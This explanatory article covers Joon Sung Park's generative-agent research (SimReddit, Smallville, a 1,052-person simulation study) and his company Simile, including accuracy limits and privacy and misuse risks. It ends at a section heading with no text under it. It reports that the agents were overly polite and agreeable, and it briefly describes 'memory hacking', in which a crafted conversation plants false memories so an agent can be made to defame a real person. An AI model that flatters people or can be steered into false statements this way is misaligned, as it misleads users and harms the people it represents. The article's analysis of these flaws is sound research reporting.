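# Joon Sung Park on generative agents and the simulation of human behavior

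## Who is Joon Sung Park, and how do his generative agents work?

Joon Sung Park is a computer scientist who builds simulations of people. At Stanford University he led the papers that introduced generative agents, programs that produce humanlike behavior using a language model and stored information about a character or a real person. In *Simulation*, a 2026 episode of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, he said that he lived in Korea until he was eleven, then in the northeastern United States, and trained as a painter before he turned to computing. After degrees from Swarthmore College and the University of Illinois, he began a doctorate in computer science in autumn 2020. Stanford University's *Joon Sung Park*, a profile page from his student years, lists him in the groups for natural language processing and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). His advisers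 were Michael Bernstein, who works on online communities, and Percy Liang, who led the Stanford group that coined the term "foundation model". He later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, with both of them. A 2026 speaker biography from the RAISE Summit conference lists him as Simile's chief executive and his doctorate as complete.

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it is given, called the prompt. A few months before Park arrived at Stanford, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model not designed for any particular task. Many of his colleagues tried such models on classification and simple text generation, but Park told Latent Space that he was interested in their ability to describe how people might behave. Because these models learn from the web, including a great deal of social media,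 a prompt that describes a person and a situation can produce a realistic account of what that person might do next.

This might help with a problem Park already had from his background in social computing, the branch of human-computer interaction that designs forums, feeds and other places where people meet online. A handful of volunteers can show a designer whether a button works, but not what happens when thousands of strangers arrive. In a small, close-knit test group, trolling may never start, and the group may need no written rules or moderators. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a 2026 podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Park said that designers can only release a prototype and see what happens, which sometimes harms the people using it.

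### Filling a forum before it opens

In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) proposed populating the platform with generated users first. Their tool, SimReddit, used GPT-3 to imitate a subreddit, one of the topic communities on the discussion site Reddit. The designer supplies the community's purpose, its rules and about ten personas, each a name with a short phrase such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 then generates similar personas to bring the total to a thousand. For each opening post, the program gives GPT-3 a prompt describing one persona and the community's purpose and rules, and GPT-3's continuation becomes the post. For replies, the prompt also contains the thread so far. The program adds another reply with a probability of around 0.65.

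The designer reads the result, changes something and runs the simulation again. In one of the paper's examples, a persona described as a bully and a troll calls impressionist painters idiots. When the rules include "be kind", the same persona says he doesn't much like impressionists but sees why others do. The designer can also add a troll or a moderator to a thread, or regenerate the same thread many times to see how much it might vary.

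To test whether SimReddit's threads looked real, the team chose 50 subreddits that had opened on or after GPT-3's release date, so the model could not repeat them from its training data, and regenerated each from its stated goal and rules. Judges saw a real conversation beside a generated one and picked the one they thought was real. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. These judges were wrong 41% of the time, while a separate group, who compared real threads with imitations by paid online workers, were wrong 32% of the time. The error rate for generated threads fell to 21% when the team left the community's goal and rules out of the prompt, and to about a third when it left out the personas.

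Individual simulated conversations were hard to tell from real ones. The test did not measure whether the simulated community as a whole had as many trolls as the real one, or the same quarrels. Park and colleagues wrote that they wanted to widen a designer's imagination, not to predict what would happen. A second study gives some support for this. Its 16 participants had all designed or moderated online communities, and each found something in the output that they had not expected. One, planning a community for sharing events in Pittsburgh, saw generated members looking for company to go sightseeing. Another, planning a forum on international affairs, saw simulated Russian trolls shift its tone.

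### The Smallville architecture

A SimReddit persona produces a comment, and nothing carries over to the next thread. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) set out to give simulated people a continuous life. They built Smallville, a town in the style of the video game The Sims, with houses, a cafe, a bar, a college and shops, and put 25 agents in it. Each agent starts as a one-paragraph description. John Lin runs a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. A version of ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, generates what the agents do and say. Verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand from here on, as they are in the paper, which compares the agents to animated Disney characters and does not claim that they have genuine agency.

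Park and colleagues' architecture stores an agent's whole history but retrieves only a little of it at a time. The full history grew too long to fit in the model's prompt, and irrelevant material distracts a model. A summary fits, but they found it too bland to be useful. When asked what she was passionate about, the cafe owner Isabella Rodriguez, working from a summary, talked about collaborations and cleanliness.

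At each time step, the game server sends every agent information about the people and objects within its visual range. The agent's memory stream stores each observation as a line of plain English, such as "The refrigerator is empty." The stream lists everything the agent has observed, concluded or planned, and records when each entry was created and last retrieved. Park told Latent Space that the team had considered a knowledge graph, which stores facts as a web of linked items, and a specially trained model, but settled on ordinary text because language models are good at reasoning about text.

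When the agent has to act or speak, a retrieval function scores every entry in the stream in three ways. Recency is a number that shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each hour of game time since the last retrieval, so a memory that the agent keeps using stays fresh. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns at the entry's creation; the prompt offers brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a breakup as an example of a 10. Tidying a room received a 2, and asking a crush out on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the situation at hand. The system converts both texts into lists of numbers, or embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for texts on related subjects. The function then rescales each of the three measures to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up:

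score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

In Smallville all three weights (the α's) equal 1. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt, as many as fit.

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose Tom asks Isabella what is happening at the cafe tomorrow evening, and her memory stream holds only three entries.

| Memory (invented values) | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Cosine | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
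|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party | 20 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.49 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.49 |
| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Sam Moore is running for mayor | 40 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.00 + 0.67 + 0.00 | 0.67 |

The raw recency of the party entry is 0.995 to the power of 20, or about 0.90. The other two entries have 0.995 and 0.82, so the party entry lies 49% of the way from the lowest to the highest. If the prompt has room for two memories, Isabella's answer will draw on the party and the pastries but not the mayoral race. Without the rescaling, age would hardly count, because at a decay rate of 0.995 an entry untouched for 48 hours still has a raw recency of 0.79.

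Agents with only raw observations are shallow, so the system also has them reflect, which means drawing general conclusions from their memories. An agent reflects whenever the importance scores of its latest observations add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The system gives the language model the agent's 100 most recent entries from the memory stream and prompts it for the three most salient questions they could answer. It then uses each question to retrieve entries, from which the model draws conclusions, such as that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research, and cites the entries that support each one. The system adds these conclusions to the memory stream, so later reflections can build on earlier ones. When the researchers asked Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, the version of him with only raw observations chose Wolfgang, a dormitory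 neighbor he met often but only in passing. With reflection, he chose Maria Lopez, who shares his interest in research.

The agents also need plans, because a language model prompted only for Klaus's current action will have him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. The system therefore first prompts the model to plan the whole day in five to eight broad pieces, based on the agent's description and a summary of the previous day. It then breaks each piece into hour-long blocks and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and stores the plan in the memory stream too.

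At every time step, the language model processes the agent's newest observations and decides whether the agent should continue with its plan or react. In the paper's example, John comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden. The system retrieves John's memories that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while he thinks about it. The model suggests that John ask about the composition, and the system rewrites John's plan from that moment on. It then generates the conversation line by line, prompting the model each time with the speaker's memories of the other person and the dialogue so far.

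### Two evaluations

Park and colleagues first tested the agents individually by interviewing them. After two days of game time, they asked the agents 25 questions, five for each of five abilities: self-knowledge, memory, planning, reaction and reflection. One was "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" They compared answers from the full architecture with answers from three versions that lacked access to some or all of the memory stream. As a human baseline, one crowdworker (a person paid for small online tasks) per agent watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memory stream and answered in character. A hundred judges, who could also watch the replay and read the memories, ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The team converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which are related to chess's Elo ratings. A higher rating means more wins.

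| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker in character | 22.95 |
| No observation, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory at all. Each part of the architecture added something, and the gaps may understate the benefit, since the reduced versions drew on memories that the full version had accumulated. The paper acknowledges that the crowdworkers were a modest benchmark. Park found four of the 25 sets of answers too poor to use, and other workers had to redo them. The paper also puts the top and bottom rows eight standard deviations apart, but the standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the figure does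 not describe how strongly the judges felt.

The second evaluation let all 25 agents live together for two game days, which took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The researchers followed two pieces of news, each known to only one agent at the start. By the end, 8 agents knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor and 13, including Isabella, knew about her Valentine's Day party. The team traced every such claim to a conversation in the agent's memory stream and found none made up. Network density, the share of all possible pairs in which each agent knows of the other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222. Five of the 12 invited agents came to the party. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest when the researchers asked but had made no plan to go.

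The party was the researchers' idea. They gave Isabella the intention to hold it at the cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14, and they wrote into Maria's description that she had a crush on Klaus. The architecture produced the rest of the agents' behavior. Isabella invited customers and decorated the cafe, Maria helped her and asked Klaus to come along, and the guests arrived on time. Park blurred this distinction when he retold the story to Sequoia Capital in 2026, saying that Isabella came up with the party herself and that Klaus did the asking. His claim in *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), is easier to defend. He said that the team designed nothing "at a societal level", and the agents had no script for spreading the word.

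The agents also made mistakes. Some came from failing to retrieve relevant memories. Tom knew that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but was unsure whether there was a party. Others came from the language model's general knowledge, as when Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Agents walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom because they assumed it held several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. They also entered shops after closing time, and some began to have lunch at the bar as they learned of more places.

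The agents' excessive politeness may be their most consequential flaw. Mei Lin ended conversations with her husband by telling him that it had been good talking to him, as always. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and eventually said she was interested in literature, though her description had not mentioned it. Park and his colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow requests and also seems to make it polite and cooperative. If so, some of the coordination around the party may owe more to this training than to how people in small towns behave, although only five of the twelve invited agents came, which suggests that they could decline.

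### Believability and accuracy

Both evaluations concern believability, a term used in animation and video games for characters that give an illusion of life. A judge can assess believability by looking at the character alone, but assessing accuracy requires a real person whose own answers can be compared with the simulation's. John Lin is fictional, so his agent can contradict its own record but cannot misrepresent anyone, and a judge might find an answer built from stereotypes about pharmacists entirely believable. The ranking shows how far believability and accuracy can differ, since answers by real people playing the characters came fourth out of five.

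Nobody knows how many people in a comparable group of 25 would have heard about the party after two days, so there is no real figure to compare with Smallville's 13 agents. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, notes that Smallville showed coherent behavior but left open whether an agent built to represent a real individual would match that person's answers and actions.

Park, Zou and colleagues took up that question in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study of 1,052 US adults that they first posted in 2024 and have since revised. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. Participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and behavior, played economic games for real money and took part in five social science experiments. The team then ran five types of simulation, which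 differed in what they told the language model about the person: basic attributes, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview transcript, or surveys and interview together. Given the interviews, the simulations matched 66% to 69% of GSS answers, depending on the language model, while participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later.

Simulated societies have meanwhile grown much larger. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) simulated the spread of opinions among a billion agents. They did this largely by replacing most calls to a language model with a small network that imitates the model's answers. Park told Latent Space in 2026 that Simile works with tens to hundreds of thousands of simulated people and hopes one day to simulate all eight billion.

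## What does Park think simulations of people are for?

Park wants people to be able to try out decisions before they make them, from the wording of an advertisement to national policy. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that customers of his company, Simile, usually start with concept testing, to learn what their users would think of a new product or marketing message. A company might now test five to ten ideas on real people, and Park would like it to test a thousand ideas on a thousand different groups.

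Further along, simulated customers might use a product for ten minutes and report what they noticed, or react to one another. Companies routinely ask Simile to simulate their earnings calls, in which executives present financial results to investors. These requests surprised Park at first. According to *The Simulation Company*, Simile's statement of its aims, customers also model litigation outcomes and test policy changes.

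Park is more interested in second-order effects, the consequences of a decision's consequences. A carmaker can ask people whether they would buy its new electric model, but it is harder to find out whether the launch would change how they see its other cars, and how that would affect the rest of the product line.

His most distant aim is a "CERN of human society", named after the European particle physics laboratory. One simulation might cost $100 million and take months to run, but would answer a fundamental question. His examples are when bank runs happen, which economists have asked him, why nations fail to act together on climate change, what signs show that a democracy is about to collapse, and how money originated. He credits Percy Liang, his co-founder, with the observation that great scientific advances often begin with a new way of measuring, such as the Hubble telescope. The comparison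 is loose, because a simulation generates its data instead of observing them, so somebody has to check them against the real world.

Park's precedent is a very simple model of segregation that the Nobel-winning economist Thomas Schelling built around 1970. Each agent is a red or blue dot on a grid. At every turn, it moves if the proportion of its neighbors that share its color is below a threshold. Schelling found that the grid could become sharply segregated even when every agent would accept being in a local minority. Park wants to run the same kind of model with agents that have the "full richness of individuals". He told his advisers that this approach could win a Nobel Prize.

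Richer agents could respond to rents, schools and family ties, which the dots in Schelling's model ignore. But Schelling's model is persuasive largely because it has only one rule and one threshold, so anyone can see what produced the segregation. If a thousand agents driven by a language model segregate, the cause could be a preference for similar neighbors, the price of housing, or a stereotype that the language model learned from the web. Researchers can change one factor at a time to find out, but they have many more factors to test.

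### Simile and its customers

After the Smallville paper, social scientists asked Park whether they could run experiments on his agents, and executives of large companies soon asked whether they could use them for market research. That interest persuaded him to start Simile with his two advisers and others. SiliconANGLE reported in *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) that Index Ventures led the company's first large funding round, announced on February 12. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that Simile raised another $200 million in July at a valuation of $2 billion.

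A customer first says which people it wants to understand. Simile recruits such people through partners, including the polling company Gallup, and questions them. Park talks of having perhaps 15 minutes with each person, and Simile is training an AI interviewer to learn as much as possible in the least time. The questions range from ordinary survey items to open prompts like "tell me the story of your life". Simile builds agents from the answers and puts them on its software platform, where the customer can ask them about other subjects too.

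The pharmacy chain CVS came to Simile because a senior vice president had read Park's work and had a cousin who knew him. CVS wanted answers to more questions than it could test on real customers. Dina writes that in autumn 2025 it used 400,000 simulated people to study how to get patients to take their medicine. The precision of such a study depends on how many real people supplied the data rather than how many are simulated, since copying or varying their agents adds no new information about the public.

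Sequoia's interviewer asked why Simile needs real people when anyone can tell a language model to answer as a 34-year-old woman in a big city. Park pointed to the gap between what people say and what they do. Online text mostly records what people say, so Simile also trains its models on randomized controlled trials, including pricing studies. He thinks life stories help to connect attitudes with behavior, but his own research offers little support for this so far. In the 1,052-person study, the two-hour interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in the economic games.

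### Does simulation need a different kind of model?

Park told Sequoia that AI companies are building rational machines for problems with objective answers. He said such models have "sort of plateaued" at simulating people, who are often irrational and disagree about values and tastes. He compares today's models to a CPU, a computer's main processor, which handles complicated tasks with a few powerful cores. Simile's model would be more like a GPU, a chip with many smaller units working in parallel. Each unit would represent a different part of the population, and none would need to be smarter than a person.

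The appendix to the 1,052-person study allows a partial check, because the team ran its simulations with both GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer Anthropic model. These are the results when each model had a person's interview transcript (GSS is the General Social Survey).

| Interview simulation | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS answers matched | 65.6% | 69.4% | 79.5% (retest after two weeks) |
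| Spread of GSS answers, relative to participants' | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' (median) | 3.3 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Average error in economic games, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.21 (retest) |

Opus 5.5 matched more GSS answers than GPT-4o in all five types of simulation, by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Its answers are also far more consistent, which may explain some of the gain. When Park and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice for 100 participants, it repeated its answer on only 79% of the questions, and an answer that varies at random will sometimes be wrong by chance. After a statistical correction for this variation, the two models were indistinguishable on the GSS. The newer model also gave less varied answers and exaggerated experimental effects more, although its effects correlated more closely with the real ones across the five experiments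 (0.91, against 0.68). The models come from different companies and GPT-4o had a more elaborate prompt, so the comparison is not a clean test of progress.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, in which 45 language models predicted what share of a group chose each answer to questions from 20 datasets. A model scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 for doing only as well as if it had assumed every answer was equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Scores rose by about the same amount each time the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, was multiplied by a given factor. Scores therefore did not plateau among the models tested, but those models are now old enough that the trend may have changed.

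Other SimBench results support Park's view. Models' scores correlated strongly with their scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning (0.94 across eight models), but much less with their scores on competition mathematics (0.48). Giving models more time to reason did not improve their results. Park and colleagues found the same when they varied the reasoning effort of Opus 5.5 for 64 participants. Its accuracy varied by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

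His best evidence concerns instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. It improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but helped less as opinion became more divided and made predictions worse on the most divided questions. They explain that the training rewards a model for concentrating on one good answer, whereas a simulated population should include unpopular answers too.

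A specialized model won't necessarily do better overall, though. SimBench includes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. Centaur preserved more of the variety in people's answers than the ordinary instruction-tuned version did, but scored only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary version.

Park's own study has a more encouraging example, in which fine-tuning, or further training on data for a particular task, raised the GSS accuracy of a relatively small model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 69.0% to 75.2% when it had both interviews and surveys. Opus 5.5, without fine-tuning, reached 72.8% with the same material. However, the smaller model had learned from other participants' answers to the test questions, and a company with a new product has no such answers. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model also lacked the diversity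 Park wants, giving the same response for nearly everyone.

A fairer test for Simile's purposes is an experiment the model has never seen. Turing Post describes SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on it improved agreement with people's answers in unseen studies by 26% over the original model and 13% over GPT-4o. This shows that specialized data can help, but GPT-4o is weak by current standards, so it is harder to say whether specialized data helps more than the next general-purpose model would.

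### How close is close enough?

Simile judges its simulations by total variation distance, which compares the shares of real and simulated people who choose each answer. If *p* is the real share for an answer and *q* the simulated share, then

total variation distance = ½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all answers

The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. It equals the smallest fraction of simulated people who would have to change their answers for the shares to match. Park told Sequoia that a distance below 0.15 is "quite strong evidence for making decisions".

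Suppose a pharmacy asks customers how they would like to hear about a missed prescription. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Real | Simulated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | 45% | 38% | 7 |
| Phone call | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Neither | 15% | 12% | 3 |

The differences add up to 20 points, so the distance is 0.10, well within Park's limit. But the pharmacy would choose phone calls even though its customers prefer texts. A simulation with a distance just under 0.15 could erase a real lead of almost 30 points, because each person who moves from one answer to the other lowers one total and raises the other. So whether 0.15 is good enough depends on how close the options are.

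It also depends on how easy the question was. Guessing that a third of customers would choose each answer gives a distance of 0.18 here, but if the real shares were 40%, 35% and 25%, the same guess would give a distance of 0.08 and pass. SimBench's score avoids this problem by dividing a model's total variation distance by the average distance from guessing equal shares on the same dataset.

A good match on the totals can hide large errors about who gave which answer. If 70% of older customers and 30% of younger ones want a phone call, and the groups are the same size, a simulation that swaps the two percentages will still get the total of 50% right. The measure also ignores the order of answers, so mistaking "agree" for "strongly agree" counts as just as large an error as mistaking it for "strongly disagree".

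Park says the threshold also applies to randomized trials, where small errors can matter more. If a new message raises the share of people who refill a prescription from 40% to 45%, but the simulation shows a rise from 40% to 54%, the distances are 0 without the message and 0.09 with it. Both are within the threshold, yet the simulated effect is nearly three times the real one. All five types of simulation in the 1,052-person study typically exaggerated effects by more than that.

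Park compares simulation today to the early days of statistics, before scientists settled on 0.05 as the usual threshold for a significant result, and says Simile is working on similar standards. A single threshold would not suit every use, because a company choosing between two close options needs a stricter one than a company looking for ideas to discard.

### Converging and diverging simulations

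When simulated people influence one another, an error by one can spread to the rest. Park told Sequoia that this matters little in simulations that converge, or reach much the same result despite small differences along the way. His example is a social network, where a few members end up with far more connections than the others. He expects such hubs to appear as long as the agents' behavior is accurate enough.

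Other simulations diverge, because one small event may change everything after it. Park's examples are whether World War I was inevitable and who will win an election. He would run such a simulation perhaps 100 times, count how often each outcome occurs, and calculate a confidence level by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling from those results to see how much the count varies. A decision-maker could also use the runs to see several possible futures to prepare for.

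The confidence level, however, applies directly only to the simulation. If a simulated bank fails in 90 of 100 runs, the usual margin of error puts the simulation's failure rate at roughly 84% to 96%, and 10,000 runs would narrow that to within a percentage point. But if the language model makes depositors too trusting, they will be too trusting in every run, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Smallville's agents, for example, were too polite, and repeating the two-day simulation would not have fixed that.

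*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes an experiment that separates consistency from accuracy. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with new human samples and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing people's.

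Convergence has a similar weakness. Random errors may cancel out, but a bias that all the agents share can lead every run to the same wrong result. Hubs are also weak evidence that the agents are realistic, because many simple rules for forming links produce them.

Weather forecasters run their models many times too, but they can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. There are far fewer bank runs and collapsing democracies to check against. A small change in confidence might also tip everyone from one outcome to another in these cases, so simulations of them probably diverge. Park acknowledges that nobody has a robust mathematical account of which simulations will converge, and calls the question "a real research frontier".

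### Who has checked Simile's accuracy?

Park told Sequoia that his agents predict people's behavior 85% as accurately as people reproduce their own. The figure comes from the 1,052-person study and covers only survey answers, with people's own consistency measured by a retest two weeks later. As Turing Post points out, it does not mean that Simile can predict 85% of purchases or votes. The study used two-hour interviews, much longer than the 15 minutes Park now talks about, but there is some support for shorter ones. When the team randomly removed 80% of each transcript, GSS accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Simile claims 85% to 99% accuracy, but Dina notes that the company produced those figures.

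Gallup is testing the method on its own panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Gallup researchers Marlar and Ritter explain that Gallup and Simile built agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 panel members, which began in autumn 2025. They say the simulated totals were close enough to people's answers to justify further work, particularly on topics near those of the interviews. But they give no figures, and Gallup is Simile's commercial partner as well as its evaluator. Because Simile sells answers on almost any subject, it also matters that the researchers haven't yet measured how accuracy declines as questions move away from the interview topics, how well the agents reproduce differences between groups, and how quickly they go out of date.

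The Pew Research Center has tested whether the general approach can predict public opinion, as it would need to before governments could try out policies on simulated citizens. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that surveys of digital twins, or simulated individuals, estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. A government that relied on them could overestimate how much the public agrees on a policy and how closely any remaining disagreement follows demographic lines.

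## What dangers does Park see, and what safeguards does he propose?

Park has warned that people may misuse simulated humans or rely on them too much. He and his co-authors first listed such dangers in the ethics section of the 2023 Smallville paper, when all their agents were still fictional.

### Risks of fictional agents

One risk is that people may become emotionally attached to an agent or come to depend on it, even though they know it is a program. Park and his co-authors proposed that agents disclose what they are, and that developers make sure the agents behave appropriately, for example by not returning a user's confession of love. Disclosure offers limited protection when people already know the agent is artificial, so most of the protection has to come from how the agent behaves.

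Wrong inferences can also do harm. Park and his co-authors imagined an agent modeled on a woman called Sal, which learns her routine so that her home can brew her coffee, help get her children ready for school and choose music to suit her mood after work. A mistake might only annoy Sal, but a similar one in another application could hurt someone. Smallville avoided the problem because it was a game. For other uses, they recommended following existing guidelines for designing AI products.

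Agents could also worsen the problems of deepfakes, misinformation and persuasion tailored to individuals. Park and his co-authors wanted any platform that hosts agents to keep an audit log, a record of what users put in and what the agents produced. A log can't prevent misuse, but it makes exposure more likely. Someone could avoid the log by building their own agents, though Park's team hoped the effort would deter some people, since the Smallville architecture had taken the team about a year.

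That obstacle is largely gone. Park and colleagues have published the code for the interview simulations in the 1,052-person study, including the AI interviewer. The method is also much simpler than Smallville's. The program puts a person's interview transcript in the prompt and tells the language model to imitate that person, so anyone with a transcript and access to a language model can do the same.

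The last risk on the list is over-reliance, where designers consult agents instead of the people who will use a product. Park and his co-authors wrote that agents should "never be a substitute for real human input". They recommended using agents for early prototypes, when participants may be hard to gather, and for theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people.

### When agents copy real people

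In *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief based on the 1,052-person study, Park, Zou and colleagues (2025) warned that a leak of the interviews could cause participants considerable harm. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each on average, telling their life stories and answering questions, including whether they or their relatives had ever been arrested. A leak would therefore also expose relatives who never agreed to take part.

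Someone could learn private things about a participant from the agent, without stealing a transcript. The team noted that someone might identify a participant by asking the agent probing questions. An agent may also reveal facts the person never stated. In the revised study, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answer about one in ten of the GSS questions used for scoring, and give the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

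The brief also warns that others could misuse a participant's likeness, or manipulate an agent into making a defamatory statement and then attribute it to the real person. The Smallville paper describes one possible method, memory hacking, in which a carefully written conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it didn't. But an agent can misrepresent someone without any manipulation. Even agents built from full interviews gave a different answer from the participant on about three in ten GSS questions, so a journalist who quoted an agent as if it were the person would often be wrong.

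The brief raises fraud and the simulation of dead people as open questions. An agent that can report where someone grew up and whom they married could help an impostor deceive a bank or a relative. The dead cannot object or withdraw, and this problem could arise in the study because about 30 participants were 75 or older and the right to withdraw lasts 25 years.

More accurate agents would be safer to rely on but also more convincing if stolen or misused, so better models won't remove the need for rules. The brief asks policymakers to consider "bright-line rules", clear limits that leave little to case-by-case judgment, on how AI agents may be used to simulate people. It does not propose specific limits. One possibility would be to ban simulations of identifiable people without their consent. Such a ban could protect far more people than any restriction on the study's own agents, because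 the published code works with anyone's transcript.

Park and his co-authors also worry that models with better reasoning could create new vulnerabilities, and they again give leaks and the misuse of participants' identities as examples.

### The warning against overclaiming

According to the brief, policymakers should use agents only for applications that researchers have validated, and should critically examine analyses that "overclaim what generative agents can actually achieve today". The brief lists two unresolved questions: how accurately agents simulate behavior as well as attitudes, and what it would take for them to estimate the effects of a policy change.

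The distinction between attitudes and behavior is easy to lose. The brief describes "general purpose agents that can simulate human attitudes" in many contexts. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the web page that introduces the brief, has almost the same sentence with "behaviors" in place of "attitudes". Yet the interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games. Park's company, Simile, goes further, saying on its home page that it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". This describes a goal, not a finished product, but it is hard to reconcile with advice to stay within a validated range.

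Park thinks the benefits of accurate agents outweigh the risks. In an interview for Stanford HAI's article *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), he said that a testbed of simulated people could make it easier to address problems such as climate change and pandemics. That benefit depends on being able to predict the effects of policies, which the brief treats as unproven. The risk to participants' privacy, however, began as soon as the team recorded the interviews.

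### Who should control an agent?

Park told Stanford HAI that an agent is a new kind of self-portrait. He said the person it portrays should own and control it, as with genomic data, and should be able to remove it "from all contexts where it is functioning" if they change their mind.

The comparison with genomic data also raises a difficulty, because a life story, like a genome, reveals something about a person's relatives. If a woman describes her brother's arrest, Park's principle gives her control of the agent, even though some of the private information is her brother's.

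A person's data is also easier to remove from some kinds of simulation than others. An interview agent consists of a transcript and a prompt, so deleting every copy of the transcript removes the agent. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters using many people's data at once, so developers can't just delete the part that came from one person. To remove it reliably, they have to retrain the model without that person's data. This is true of the model Park and his co-authors fine-tuned for the study. If Simile also trains its model on interviews, requests to withdraw will be much harder to honor.

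### Consent and the agent bank

The study gave participants some control, though not ownership. The team spent six months working with Stanford's institutional review board, the ethics committee that must approve research on people. The researchers told participants before the interview that the interviewer was an AI. They programmed it not to press anyone who explicitly refused to answer for privacy reasons. Participants have 25 years to withdraw, and the consent terms allow only academic use of their data, which Stanford holds.

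To share the agents without handing over the interviews, the team planned an agent bank. Researchers would send questions to a Stanford server through an API, a connection between programs, and receive the agents' answers. The plan has two levels of access:

- Academic researchers who sign a usage agreement can get aggregated answers to fixed tasks, such as the surveys in the study. They can choose a group of agents to query and suggest new questions for the team to review.
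- Researchers who want individual agents to answer their own questions must first explain the purpose of the project and how it might harm participants. They get access only if the team approves.

Access to aggregated answers is safer than access to each agent's own responses. But the research that most interests Park simulates agents influencing one another, which requires the individual responses.

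Aggregation also protects people only if the group is large enough. About five of the participants were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, so the average answer for the men among them might be a single agent's answer. The plan does not set a minimum group size.

In the 2025 brief, the team described this access in the present tense. Under the somewhat different arrangement in the revised study, academics can apply for participants' survey answers, with identifying details removed, and the simulations' answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues have not publicly released the interviews or the agents built from them.

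### Did the team build an audit log?

Stanford HAI reported in January 2025 that the team had "established an audit log for the use of every agent", which let participants see what their agents were doing and control them. Four months later, in the policy brief, Park and colleagues wrote only that they had "proposed the possibility" of such a log, which a participant could use to give permission and later withdraw it. The log for participants was most likely still a proposal in May 2025, since the brief is more recent and the researchers wrote it themselves.

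The confusion may come from another log. In the first version of the study, from November 2024, the team said it would record how researchers used the API. That record would help the team catch misuse, but it would not show participants anything.

The difference affects how useful the right to withdraw is, because someone who can't see how researchers are using their agent has little way of knowing when to object. The brief suggests that funders could require such protections in the terms of their grants, and that policymakers should explore individual rights to see and delete one's data. Either measure would protect participants more than a promise from the researchers does.

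### Do simulated people displace real ones?

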